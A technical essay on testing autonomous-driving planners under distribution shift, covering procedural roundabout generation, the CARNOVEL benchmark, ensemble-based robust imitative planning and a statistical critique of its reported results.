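A simple roundabout generator might start by randomly choosing a radius R, the number of approach roads and the angle that sets each road's position around the circle. It would then check that the roads don't overlap. An approach 10 metres wide takes up about 10/R radians of the circle, or 38 degrees when R is 15 metres, so two approaches only 30 degrees apart would overlap and the program would have to choose again. Finally, it would join each approach to the circle with a curve that a car can follow, and write the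 lanes and their connections to a road file.

A roundabout's radius determines how fast the car can safely go. At speed v on a circle of radius R, the car's sideways acceleration is v²/R. At 30 km/h, this is about 2.3 m/s² on a 30-metre radius and 4.6 m/s² on a 15-metre one. With a generator that steps through the radii between these two values, an experimenter could find the point at which a planner begins to leave its lane. Five fixed tasks show only whether the planner can handle the roundabouts they include.

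Roads in a town also have to connect to the roads around them. In *Procedural Generation of Complex Roundabouts for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Ikram, Muktadir and Whitehead (2023) generate roundabouts based on the geometry of the nearby roads. They consider roundabouts a key type of road segment that earlier work on simulated testing had not thoroughly investigated.

Outside CARLA, the simulator PGDrive and its successor MetaDrive build maps by joining ready-made blocks such as curves, ramps, junctions and roundabouts, so experimenters can choose how many different maps to train on. CARNOVEL uses only one training map, so its results can't show whether a planner fails on roundabouts because imitation generalizes badly or because one small town is too little to generalize from. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by training the same planner on, for example, 1, 10 and 100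 generated maps without roundabouts, then testing each version on the same roundabouts. If success rose steadily with the number of maps, that would suggest the problem was the training data, whereas no improvement would suggest it was the learning method.

CARLA can also use real roads. CARLA's *Generate maps with OpenStreetMap* explains how to convert data from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain, into an OpenDRIVE file for the simulator. Users can adjust settings such as the generation of traffic lights. This gives access to a huge number of real junctions, but nothing is random unless the user picks the places at random. The converted file supplies only the road definition. A CARLA map also includes the buildings, trees and signs that a camera would see, and these have to come from elsewhere.

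### Hand-chosen and generated tasks compared

Generated tasks have a clear advantage in coverage. Suppose a planner completes every one of n tasks that a program has drawn independently. With 95% confidence, its failure rate over everything that the program can produce is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 45% for five tasks and 1% for 300. A system could therefore pass on five randomly sampled roundabouts and still fail on nearly half of the roundabouts they were drawn from. CARNOVEL's five roundabouts do not support even that weak conclusion, because Filos and colleagues selected them rather than sampling them at random, and nobody can say what larger set they represent.

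A team that looks for difficult scenes will also tend to keep the ones that make planners fail, so performance will drop more on them than on typical new scenes. Filos and colleagues also designed the planner that did best in their comparison. Nothing in the paper suggests that they picked tasks to suit it, but using a program that follows a published rule to choose the tasks would remove that doubt. The program could also produce new tasks after the planners are finished, so developers couldn't tune their planners to them as they can to a public list of 27.

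However, the bound applies only to tasks the program can produce. If the program makes roundabouts of every size but all of them are flat and empty, the bound doesn't cover a roundabout on a hill in heavy traffic. The program's author decides what it can vary, much as Filos and colleagues decided on four families. Whether people choose a few tasks by hand or a few parameters for a generator, the suite will lack any feature they didn't think of.

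Hand-chosen tasks are easier to keep solvable than program-generated ones, because a person can look at a route and see that a car could drive it. A program may close off a road or create a bend too tight for a car. Benchmark designers usually have a competent driver attempt each task first, then discard the tasks it fails. But if that driver is a rule-based expert that can't cope with a scene, this check removes the scene even when a better planner could have handled it.

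Filos and colleagues could have used the autopilot to check that the CARNOVEL tasks are solvable, because OATomobile includes it as a ready-made agent, but they list no success rate for it on those tasks. The published planner scores are enough to confirm that some of the tasks are solvable. AbnormalTurns has seven equally weighted tasks, so a planner that never completed one of them could score at most 6/7, or 85.7%. The best planner in the original study scored 87.1%, so it completed each task at least once. Likewise, a score of 97.5% on Hills means that all four of its tasks are solvable.

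It is less certain that every task in the other two families can be completed. Francis and colleagues report 76.4% on BusyTown and 80% on Roundabouts, so their planner must have completed at least nine of the eleven BusyTown tasks and at least four of the five roundabouts. Up to two BusyTown tasks and one roundabout could therefore be impossible. A task that a planner has completed once may also be impossible from other initial states, for example when traffic has permanently blocked a junction. This matters most for BusyTown, where crowding could make a perfect score impossible for any driver.

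Neither method is generally more realistic. Hand-chosen routes run through CARLA's towns, which people designed to look like towns. A route through a converted OpenStreetMap network follows real roads, but the land beside them may be empty. A junction assembled from random parameters may be valid but unlike anything engineers would build, so a failure there would be weak evidence of how a system drives on public roads.

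Traffic also needs to be realistic. Nadar, Lafon and Härri rebuilt roundabout traffic in CARLA from RounD, a dataset of recorded driving at roundabouts. They had CARLA's vehicles closely reproduce the origins, destinations, paths and speeds of the recorded vehicles. This traffic is more lifelike than autopilot traffic, but it creates a problem in a closed-loop test. The more closely a vehicle follows a recording, the less it can react to the car under test, which was not in the recording. If that car hesitates at the entry, a vehicle on a fixed schedule may drive into it where a human driver would have braked.

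To control the shift, making each test differ from a familiar one in a single known way matters more than who or what picks the tasks. CARNOVEL's hand-picked routes do not meet this condition, because the roundabout routes are also in a new town. Random routes across a new town are worse, because many would never reach a roundabout and their scores would reflect ordinary driving. A road generator could do better by producing two versions of the same street that differ only in the junction. A designer can also do this by hand, by changing one element of a route and keeping the original for comparison. Fail2Drive does this with a toolbox for building new scenarios and a check that each can be solved.

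## How an ensemble of models chooses a plan

Filos and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL together with a planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), which had the highest success rate in three of the suite's four task families. RIP trains an ensemble of models on the same demonstrations. Each model rates possible plans by how likely the expert would be to drive them, and the car follows the plan with the best combined rating. RIP treats a wide spread in the ratings as a sign that the demonstrations did not cover the situation.

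### How one model rates a plan

RIP builds on the deep imitative model (DIM), which Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, developed as a planner in its own right. In the original DIM, a plan y has 40 positions, s₁ to s_T, a tenth of a second apart, so it covers four seconds. The model works out a probability density for the whole plan, one position at a time:

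q(y | x; θ) = Πₜ N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

Here N is the normal (Gaussian) density, μₜ is the expert's expected position at step t, and Σₜ describes how far and in which directions the expert's position might vary around it. The network computes both μₜ and Σₜ from the observation x and the plan's earlier positions. The model is called "autoregressive" because it uses those earlier positions.

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it poorly describes a junction where the expert might turn left or right. The autoregressive form solves this by predicting each position from the earlier ones. If the first few positions of a plan lie slightly to the left, the network can predict that the next ones will lie further left, and likewise for the right. The density over whole plans can then have two peaks with a gap between them.

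Planners use the logarithm of q, which turns the product into a sum over steps. If the standard deviation at some step is 0.5 metres in every direction, placing the car one metre from the expected position lowers log q by 1² ÷ (2 × 0.5²) = 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the same displacement lowers it by 50.

This rating doesn't depend on the destination, so the planner adds a goal term. For a goal position g and a tolerance ε, it is

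log p(G | y) = −‖s_T − g‖² ÷ (2ε²) + constant

DIM looks for the plan that maximizes log q(y | x; θ) + log p(G | y). A larger ε reduces the goal's weight relative to the imitation term.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested this balance by placing the goals on the wrong side of the road and increasing ε. The car completed all ten drives in Town01 and seven of ten in Town02, and it spent only 0.34% and 3.16% of the time in the wrong lane, respectively. The imitation term can therefore protect the car from a bad goal. But nothing else in the basic objective corrects the imitation term if it is wrong in an unfamiliar scene.

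### Combining several models

RIP trains K models instead of one. For each model, Filos and colleagues draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking N demonstrations at random from a dataset of N and allowing repeats. Each sample omits about 37% of the demonstrations. Each network also starts from different random weights. The planner then solves

y* = arg max over y of { ⊕ₖ log q(y | x; θₖ) + log p(G | y) }

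where ⊕ stands for a rule that reduces K ratings to one number. The choice of rule gives four planners:

| Planner | Combined rating |
|---|---|
| DIM | The rating from one model |
| RIP-BCM (best-case model) | The highest of the K ratings |
| RIP-MA (model averaging) | The average |
| RIP-WCM (worst-case model) | The lowest |

Filos and colleagues include RIP-BCM as a baseline and propose the average and the minimum as their methods. The minimum comes from robust control, where researchers look for actions with the best outcome under the worst plausible assumptions.

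No formula gives the best plan, so the planner starts with a random one and improves it by gradient ascent, moving the plan's positions in small steps that raise the objective. With RIP-WCM, the imitation part of each step raises the plan's score under whichever model currently gives it the lowest score. The search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

RIP measures disagreement about a plan by the variance of its ratings:

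u(y) = Varₖ[log q(y | x; θₖ)]

The same number can trigger a crash warning or a request for human help.

### Three models and four plans

Suppose three models rate four plans, A to D, which all end equally close to the goal, so the goal term does not affect the choice.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −8 | **−1** | −6.00 | −9 | 12.67 |
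| B | −9 | −2 | −8 | −2 | −6.33 | −9 | 9.56 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4.00 | **−4** | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −6 | −2 | **−3.33** | −6 | 3.56 |

Plan A's three ratings differ from their average of −6 by 5, 3 and 2, so their variance is (5² + 3² + 2²) ÷ 3 = 12.67.

A DIM planner that uses model 1 chooses A, and so does RIP-BCM. The other two models assign A likelihoods about 3,000 and 1,100 times lower than model 1 does, but neither planner takes this into account. The DIM planner's choice also depends on which model it happens to use, since with model 3 it would have chosen C. RIP-MA chooses D, which scores highly under two models. RIP-WCM rejects D because it scores −6 under model 3, and chooses C, which scores no lower than −4 under any model.

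The example doesn't show that C is safer than D. If model 3 is wrong about D, RIP-WCM has rejected the better plan. RIP-WCM protects the car only if a low rating from a single model usually means something is wrong with the plan.

Filos and colleagues calculate the variance for the plan that the planner has chosen, so a low value means that the models agree about that plan, though the scene may still be unfamiliar. For example, RIP-WCM chooses C, whose variance is zero, even though the models disagree strongly about A and B.

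A high variance can also come from an unusual plan in a familiar scene. Suppose two models predict positions 0.2 metres apart, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Along the line through these positions, the variance is 0.04 for a planned position half a metre from their midpoint and 4 for one five metres away, although the models' predictions are the same. A distant goal that pulls the plan away from the predicted path can therefore raise the variance even when nothing in the scene is new.

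### What RIP-MA averages

Filos and colleagues say RIP-MA uses the "predictive posterior", the usual Bayesian way of combining models. For K equally credible models, that would be the ordinary average of their densities, (1/K) Σₖ qₖ. RIP-MA instead averages the log-densities, which ranks plans by the geometric mean, (Πₖ qₖ)^(1/K). Their table of operators does label it a geometric mean.

The ordinary and geometric means lead to different choices. In the example, the ordinary means are 0.123 for A, 0.045 for B, 0.018 for C and 0.091 for D, so ranking plans by the Bayesian predictive density would select A, as RIP-BCM does. The logarithm of the ordinary mean is never more than log K (1.1 for three models) below the highest rating, so one high rating is enough to give a plan a good score. RIP-MA is more cautious because it averages the logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean,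 and one very low rating is enough to give a plan a bad score.

RIP-MA still has a Bayesian justification if the planner treats log q as a utility, a measure of how good a plan is, and maximizes its expected value over the models. Filos and colleagues also suggest treating log q as a utility. This makes RIP-MA a reasonable decision rule, but the expected value it maximizes is not the probability that the expert would drive the plan.

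Averaging logarithms gives more influence to models with narrow densities, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose one model predicts a lateral position of 0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and another predicts 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. RIP-MA would put the car at 0.02 metres and RIP-WCM at 0.28 metres, so the second model has little effect on either result. If the first model is overconfident because the scene is new to it, neither rule corrects the mistake.

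### Do models disagree where data are missing?

RIP relies on its models agreeing in familiar scenes and disagreeing in unfamiliar ones. The demonstrations barely constrain a network's output in situations they don't cover, so networks trained from different starting weights and on different bootstrap samples can extrapolate differently there. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), each network "converges to a different local optimum".

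*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses this effect to train a separate driving policy. It trains five imitation models for 2,000 passes over their data, without stopping early, so that they fit the demonstrations closely but extrapolate differently elsewhere. The policy earns a reward of +1 where the five models agree on steering and speed, and −1 where they disagree. This teaches it to stay in situations like those in the demonstrations. RIP applies its ensemble only while the car is driving and doesn't use disagreement in training.

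Uncertainty also appears to predict failure. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorts 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish was 1.01% in the group with the lowest uncertainty and 14.96% in the group with the highest. After a simple correction fitted on other maps, the uncertainty also gave fairly accurate probabilities of failure.

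This evidence supports RIP only indirectly. The uncertainty came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, rather than from separately trained models. The validation maps were new but probably resembled the training maps, so the result is mainly about difficult drives rather than new kinds of scene. Even in the most uncertain group, 85% of drives ended without a failure, so a car that stopped whenever its uncertainty reached that level would usually stop unnecessarily.

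#### Shared errors

Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all make. For example, in every bootstrap sample from Town01, the car starts a left turn by steering left, so at a roundabout all three models might score highly a plan E that turns left into oncoming traffic. If each scored it −0.5, the variance of its scores would be zero, and all four planners in the example would choose E.

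In contrast, *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) argues that each model in an ensemble may rely on misleading patterns in the data, but combining the models cancels some of the effect because they rely on different patterns. This is plausible when the data contain several such patterns. For example, one model might brake because of a construction sign and another because of the cones. The argument is much less plausible for a pattern that holds in every demonstration.

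Shared errors also limit how much adding models helps. Suppose each of three models overrates a dangerous plan in 20% of unfamiliar scenes. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.8% of scenes, and adding more models pushes that rate toward zero. If half of each model's errors come from a pattern that every model learned, they are all wrong together in at least 10% of scenes, no matter how many models are added.

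The models also receive the same sensor data. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement a "heuristic proxy" for epistemic uncertainty and warns that a vehicle hidden from the sensors may cause no disagreement. Its ensemble predicts the next observation, while RIP's models rate plans. The same problem can arise in RIP, because if a hidden car leaves no trace in the observation, every model receives what looks like an ordinary empty road.

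#### Tests on recorded and simulated data

Malinin and colleagues reused RIP to predict the paths of vehicles in real traffic. They trained it on recordings from Moscow in dry weather and tested it on shifted data from other cities and weather conditions. They used AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score separated familiar from shifted scenes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scores would give 50%. On the final test data, one version of RIP reached 52.8% with one model and 52.1% with five. A version built on DIM reached 51.8% with one model and 50.9% with five.

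These results are poor, but they don't test RIP's variance. The score is based on the negated average of the likelihoods that the ensemble assigns to its five best plans. It can be high at a junction that every model has learned well, because the driver has several options there. Malinin and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity explains the low figures, and recommend looking for a better score in the distribution of log-likelihoods.

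De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, reached 71.0% on the same dataset without an ensemble. They trained an extra network component to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. Their novelty score is the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction error is to small changes in the component's internal values. Their figures for RIP are the same as those from 2021, so the comparison adds no new evidence about RIP. Their own score is also inconsistent, because unfamiliar manoeuvres in another dataset, Argoverse, often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones.

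Recent work outside driving suggests that disagreement between models is better for ranking situations than for estimating the size of an error. In the robot forecasts that *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines, disagreement was smaller than the actual error both one step and 100 steps ahead, but it ranked the 100-step errors better than counting how far ahead each forecast was. A planner with the same problem could still use disagreement to identify its riskiest moments, provided its designers set the threshold from observed failures.

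The robot study also found that models that shared no layers gave better-calibrated uncertainty than models that shared a trunk. RIP's models are separate networks, so they have the better design in this respect. Separate networks are also larger in total, which may explain part of the advantage. The comparison at equal size had too little data to show whether it does.

A planner's own decisions can make an ensemble less reliable. In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026), simulated robotic boats map an oil spill and use uncertainty to decide where to measure next. Boats guided by deep-learning models concentrated 49–82% of their measurements on the spill, compared with 30–32% under a method that relied less on uncertainty. The ensemble's error away from the spill grew with this concentration, not with the number of places measured. RIP's uncertainty estimates could likewise be good on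 recordings but worse in a closed-loop test.

### Softer rules

RIP-WCM depends entirely on each plan's lowest rating, so one bad model can make the ratings useless. Suppose a badly trained fourth model gives −10 to all four plans in the example. If −10 is then the lowest rating for every plan, the ratings no longer favor C over A. Only the goal term can still distinguish the plans, so the imitation models have no effect on the choice. RIP-MA would still choose D, because giving every plan the same extra rating doesn't change which one has the highest average.

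Filos and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest softer operators, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the lowest share of the ratings. With the original three models, averaging the lowest two ratings gives −8.5 for A and B and −4 for C and D, so the choices of RIP-WCM and RIP-MA tie. With the useless fourth model added, the same average is −7 for C and −8 for D, so the planner can again distinguish the plans and chooses C.

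Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Malinin and colleagues tried the average minus one standard deviation, which would choose C in the three-model example. It made almost no difference on their development data. With five models, the confidence-weighted average error of the predicted paths was 1.031 metres with the penalty and 1.026 without it for one type of model, and 1.407 and 1.408 for DIM. These were open-loop predictions scored over five paths at once, so changing which path came first would hardly affect the score. The choice of rule could matter more in a closed-loop test, where the car follows only one plan.

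Softer rules help when a model is too pessimistic, but not when every model misses a danger. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tests decision rules on a toy driving problem, where a program chooses an action after a detector lists the plausible hazards. One rule prepares for the worst hazard on the list, and its actual losses began to rise once the list was allowed to miss the truth in more than about 3% of cases. RIP-WCM likewise guards against a danger only if at least one model gives the dangerous plan a low rating.

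### Cost and faster alternatives

An ensemble planner requires training K networks and running all of them at every step of the search. *Mimir* (2025) criticizes one such method for greatly increasing the computation needed for deployment.

Filos and colleagues tried replacing gradient ascent with a trajectory library, which they built by grouping the expert's plans into 64 clusters and keeping the central plan of each. The planner rates all 64 plans and picks the best, which is about 20 times faster than gradient ascent. It drove just as well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse out of distribution, so they used gradient ascent for the CARNOVEL experiments. This is probably because every plan in the library is a typical manoeuvre from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain no roundabouts, the library may have no plan that fits one.

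*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, a CARLA planner that avoids the extra computation of running several networks. It uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into 128 plans for each observation. EnDfuser processes about 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, the planner it is based on. If the speeds in the 128 plans vary too much, a safety rule makes the car brake.

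This spread measures how much several plans from one EnDfuser model differ, whereas RIP's variance measures how much several models' ratings of one plan differ. At a familiar junction where the expert sometimes stopped and sometimes drove on, EnDfuser's plans should vary even though the model has plenty of data. In an unfamiliar scene, they could all contain the same mistake.

The braking rule helped only a little. On the LAV benchmark, which tests planners in two towns excluded from training, it raised EnDfuser's driving score by 1.7%. On Longest6, which uses the training towns and denser traffic, it reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the driving score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often.

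## Success under shift: the CARNOVEL results

To test whether RIP's rules for combining models get the car to its destination more often, Filos and colleagues ran DIM, the three RIP variants and three planners from earlier work on CARNOVEL. RIP-MA and RIP-WCM had the best results overall, but they still failed in more than half of the roundabout episodes.

### Seven planners

Conditional imitation learning (CIL) is behaviour cloning with a route command as an extra input. A network can't predict from sensor data alone whether the expert will turn left or right at a junction, so CIL makes a single prediction for the command it is given. CILRS, the planner from the NoCrash study, is a later version of CIL.

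Learning by cheating (LbC) trains two planners in turn. A privileged planner, the teacher, learns to drive from the simulator's true state, including an annotated view from above. A student with only a forward-facing camera then learns to copy the teacher. In the CARNOVEL results, "LbC" is the student and "LbC-GT" (for "ground truth") is the teacher.

| Success rate (%) | Input | AbnormalTurns | BusyTown | Hills | Roundabouts |
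|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | LiDAR | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| LbC | Camera | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| LbC-GT | True state | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| DIM | LiDAR | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| RIP-BCM | LiDAR | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP-MA | LiDAR | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP-WCM | LiDAR | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The paper's text reports success rates of almost 0% for both LbC and DIM in Roundabouts, but its table lists 8% for LbC and 20% for DIM. Based on the table, DIM did as well there as CIL and better than RIP-BCM.

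### Reading the ± figures

The paper gives RIP-MA's success rate in Hills as 97.50 ± 7.90, with the 7.90 labeled in the caption as a standard error. It is almost certainly a standard deviation, which measures how much the individual results differ from one another. A standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if the whole test were repeated.

RIP-MA made 40 attempts in Hills and succeeded in 39. Suppose these came in ten rounds, each with one attempt at each of the four tasks. Nine rounds then scored 100% and one scored 75%, and the standard deviation of the ten scores is

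√[(9 × 2.5² + 22.5²) ÷ 9] = 7.91

The standard error of their average would be 7.91 ÷ √10, or 2.5. The same calculation reproduces 27 of the 28 ± figures for success in the full results, apart from differences in the last digit. The exception is DIM in BusyTown, whose success rate must also contain a small error, because no whole number of successes in 110 episodes gives 47.13%.

The figures for LbC and LbC-GT make sense only if these two planners drove five rounds, not the ten the paper describes. For example, LbC's 8.00 ± 10.95 in Roundabouts matches three rounds with no successes and two with one success each. Its 8% is therefore probably 2 successes in 25 episodes.

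### What five roundabouts can show

RIP-WCM succeeded in 21 of 50 Roundabouts episodes and DIM in 10 of 50. If the episodes were independent, a 95% Wilson interval would give the range of underlying success rates that are compatible with each result. For a measured rate p over n episodes, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The resulting intervals are 29–56% for RIP-WCM and 11–33% for DIM. They overlap slightly, but if the two planners were equally good and all episodes were independent, a gap this large between their success rates would appear only about 2% of the time.

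However, the episodes are far from independent. If RIP-WCM had a 42% chance of completing every roundabout, its score would vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 22 points. The reported standard deviation is 6.32, which fits nine rounds with two successes and one round with three. The simplest explanation is that the planner completed the same two roundabouts every time, completed a third once, and never completed the other two.

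These numbers also give an estimate of ρ, the correlation between two attempts at the same task. Let pᵢ be the chance of success on roundabout i, and assume that the five attempts in a round don't affect one another. The average number of successes per round is Σpᵢ = 2.1 and the variance is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.1, so Σpᵢ² = 2.0. Then

ρ = (2.0/5 − 0.42²) ÷ (0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.92

With ρ = 0.92, the 50 episodes are worth 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.92), or about 5.4 independent ones. The intervals become much wider if each planner's result counts as five attempts:

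| | 50 independent episodes | 5 independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RIP-WCM | 29–56% | 12–77% (2 successes) |
| DIM or CIL | 11–33% | 4–62% (1 success) |

RIP-WCM's lead over DIM in this family is therefore about one roundabout. Even if one planner did better on all five roundabouts, that would be weak evidence of a general difference. If two planners were equally likely to do better on any given roundabout, this would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

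Repeated attempts are more informative in some other families. In AbnormalTurns, RIP-WCM's score varies by 14 points between rounds, close to the 13 expected from independent attempts. In BusyTown, RIP-MA's score varies by 23 points, compared with the 14 expected from independent attempts. Some whole rounds apparently went well and others badly, perhaps because the episodes in a round shared traffic settings.

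### Did the combination rule make the difference?

DIM and the RIP variants offer the fairest comparison in the table because they share a sensor, training data and type of model. They differ mainly in how many models score a plan and how the planner combines the scores. Over all 270 episodes, DIM succeeded in about 142, RIP-BCM in 137, RIP-MA in 188 and RIP-WCM in 186. RIP-MA and RIP-WCM also beat DIM in each of the four families, by 10 to 28 points, so their lead doesn't depend on any one family.

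RIP-BCM serves as a control because it also has an ensemble but uses only the highest rating of each plan. It did no better than DIM with one model, so training more models was not enough. The gain seems to come from letting a low rating count against a plan. There is no sign that the worst-case rule is better than averaging, since RIP-MA and RIP-WCM are two successes apart.

The published code complicates this explanation. In a short listing on Filos and colleagues' project page, the option called "WCM" takes the minimum of the *negated* ratings, and the planner then minimizes that value. In the earlier example, plan A had ratings of −1, −9 and −8, and plan C had −4 from all three models. The minimum negated rating is 1 for A and 4 for C, so the code would choose A, which is the best-case choice. The option called "BCM" has the opposite mistake.

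If the experiments ran this code, the RIP-WCM and RIP-BCM labels in the table are swapped, and the optimistic rule beat the pessimistic one. The paper doesn't show whether the experiments ran it. RIP-MA's lead over DIM holds either way, because negating the ratings and minimizing their average is the same as maximizing the average.

The results also don't show how much the scores depend on chance in training. The ± figures measure variation across repeated drives, and the paper gives no scores for planners retrained from different random seeds. Codevilla and colleagues found on NoCrash that the seed alone could change a success rate by up to 42%. An ensemble probably reduces this variation, but DIM's single model might have been trained from an unlucky seed.

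The newer *Dreaming Across Towns* handles this better by training each method from several seeds, testing every trained model for 60 episodes per new town, and comparing the methods seed by seed. It still draws those 60 episodes from only six routes, so each route comes up about ten times, as in CARNOVEL.

### Infractions and distance

CARNOVEL also measures infractions per kilometre, but the table's unit is unclear. The column heading includes a factor of 10⁻³, so RIP-MA's 0.26 in Hills could mean 0.00026 infractions per kilometre, or about one every 3,800 km. The text gives the same result as 0.26 per kilometre.

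The text's figure of 0.26 infractions per kilometre must be right. RIP-MA's 40 episodes averaged 196 m, or 7.8 km in total, so that rate gives two infractions. At 0.00026 per kilometre, the total would be 0.002 infractions, which is impossible. The heading may refer to thousandths of an infraction per metre, which is the same as infractions per kilometre.

At least one of those two infractions seems to have occurred in an episode that was still counted as a success, contrary to the paper's definition. RIP-MA failed only one episode in Hills, but the infractions appear to come from different rounds. The infraction rate's ± figure is 0.54. If that is also a standard deviation between rounds, it fits one infraction in each of two rounds, since two in the same round would give about 0.81.

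A low infraction rate can also be misleading. In AbnormalTurns, LbC-GT had the lowest rate of the seven planners, 3.68 per kilometre, but reached its destination in only 3% of episodes. RIP-MA reached its destination in 84% of episodes and had a rate of 7.86. However, LbC-GT drove an average of 217 m per episode and RIP-MA 102 m, so both committed about 0.80 infractions per episode.

### Sensing or planning?

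LbC-GT's scores suggest that planning fails under distribution shift even when perception is perfect. Although it received the true simulator state, it succeeded in only 3% of episodes in AbnormalTurns, 5% in Hills and none in Roundabouts. A missed car or a misjudged distance can't explain those failures. In traffic, accurate information about other road users still seems to help a great deal. LbC-GT succeeded in 65% of BusyTown episodes, compared with 20% for its camera-driven student.

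RIP-MA and RIP-WCM completed most of the turn tasks and averaged 102 m, so the routes are probably about that long. LbC-GT and LbC drove more than 200 m on average but almost never arrived, possibly because they missed the turn and kept going. In Roundabouts, LbC-GT covered only 123 m, less than any of the other six planners, so it may have crashed or got stuck.

CARNOVEL's success rate doesn't distinguish these failures. The benchmark *LaWanle* (2026) reports separately how often a car fails to take the turn, leaves the drivable area, causes a collision, stalls or never reaches the junction. It has 269 turns from three other simulators, compared with seven in AbnormalTurns, and gives a 95% interval with each pass rate.

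CIL and DIM learned from the same autopilot as LbC-GT, and they succeeded in 66% and 74% of the AbnormalTurns episodes. LbC-GT's failures therefore don't show that imitation in Town01 leaves a planner unable to handle unusual turns. The cause must be something that distinguishes LbC-GT and LbC from the other planners.

The test set-up could explain this. The two LbC planners apparently drove half as many rounds as the others, and their distances are odd. In BusyTown, LbC-GT averaged 400 m per episode and RIP-MA 170 m, although their success rates were almost the same. If both drove the same routes, LbC-GT must have wandered for hundreds of metres in its failed episodes. LbC-GT and RIP-MA may instead have driven different routes, or under different rules for ending an episode.

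Giving a planner the true state rules out sensor errors, but the planner can still misinterpret an unfamiliar state. For example, an exact top-down view of a roundabout shows a shape that never appeared in training, and the network has to interpret that shape before it can plan.

The student also outscored its teacher in Hills, 50% to 5%. If the teacher simply had better information, it should have done at least as well. The teacher's view from above may hide slopes that the student's camera would show, but the paper doesn't test this. LbC-GT's results show that accurate sensing is not sufficient on CARNOVEL. Finding out whether sensing or planning limits RIP would require training RIP itself on the true state.

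### No ordinary score for comparison

CARNOVEL has no matched ordinary tasks, so its results can't show how much any of the seven planners lost because of the shift. RIP-MA beat DIM by 17 points over the whole suite. That lead would be due entirely to robustness to novelty if the two planners were level on ordinary streets, but entirely to better driving in general if RIP-MA also led by 17 points there.

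The older success rates in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), for the original CARLA tasks in Town01, offer a rough reference. CIL scored between 83% and 98% on the four tasks, and LbC scored 100% on all of them, including the task with one turn. Scoring rules alone are unlikely to explain a fall from 100% on ordinary turns to 0% on abnormal ones.

Comparing CIL's results on CARNOVEL with its original results doesn't properly measure the generalization gap. The original tasks allowed collisions, and the original CIL drove from camera images, while the version on CARNOVEL uses LiDAR. The two sets of results may also come from different versions of the simulator.

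Near-perfect scores in Town02 don't fill the gap either, because that town is so similar to Town01. According to *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), a benchmark with more towns adds freeways, US-style junctions, stop signs, lane changes and merging as well as roundabouts. A planner may encounter several of these on the way to a CARNOVEL roundabout. The paired routes that Gerstenecker and colleagues built for Fail2Drive avoid this problem.

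Differences in inputs and implementation also confound comparisons between planners. RIP-WCM's lead over LbC could come from its LiDAR input, and its lead over CIL could come partly from route information, since RIP receives a goal position and CIL receives a command. Filos and colleagues used the reference implementations of CIL, LbC and LbC-GT but wrote their own versions of DIM and RIP, which they may have known better how to tune.

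### A modular planner

Francis and colleagues claimed a new best result on CARNOVEL in a 2022 workshop paper. They argued that a single network has to do too many jobs at once, and split the driving task into modules. Their planner, distribution-aware goal prediction (DGP), works as follows:

1. A perception module converts the front camera image into a top-down representation that highlights obstacles.
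2. A second module estimates where the expert might be a fixed number of time steps later, and samples several possible goals. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes simple random noise into a more complicated probability distribution.
3. A controller with a simple mathematical model of the car works out steering and acceleration for reaching each goal.
4. A ranking module discards the weaker candidates.

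The table compares DGP with RIP-MA and RIP-WCM. Francis and colleagues include only RIP-WCM, under the name RIP.

| Family | RIP-MA success (%) | RIP-WCM success (%) | DGP success (%) | RIP-WCM distance (m) | DGP distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbnormalTurns | 84.3 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 102 | 109 |
| BusyTown | 64.5 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 167 | 127 |
| Hills | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 191 | 193 |
| Roundabouts | 38.0 | 42.0 | 80.0 | 217 | 126 |

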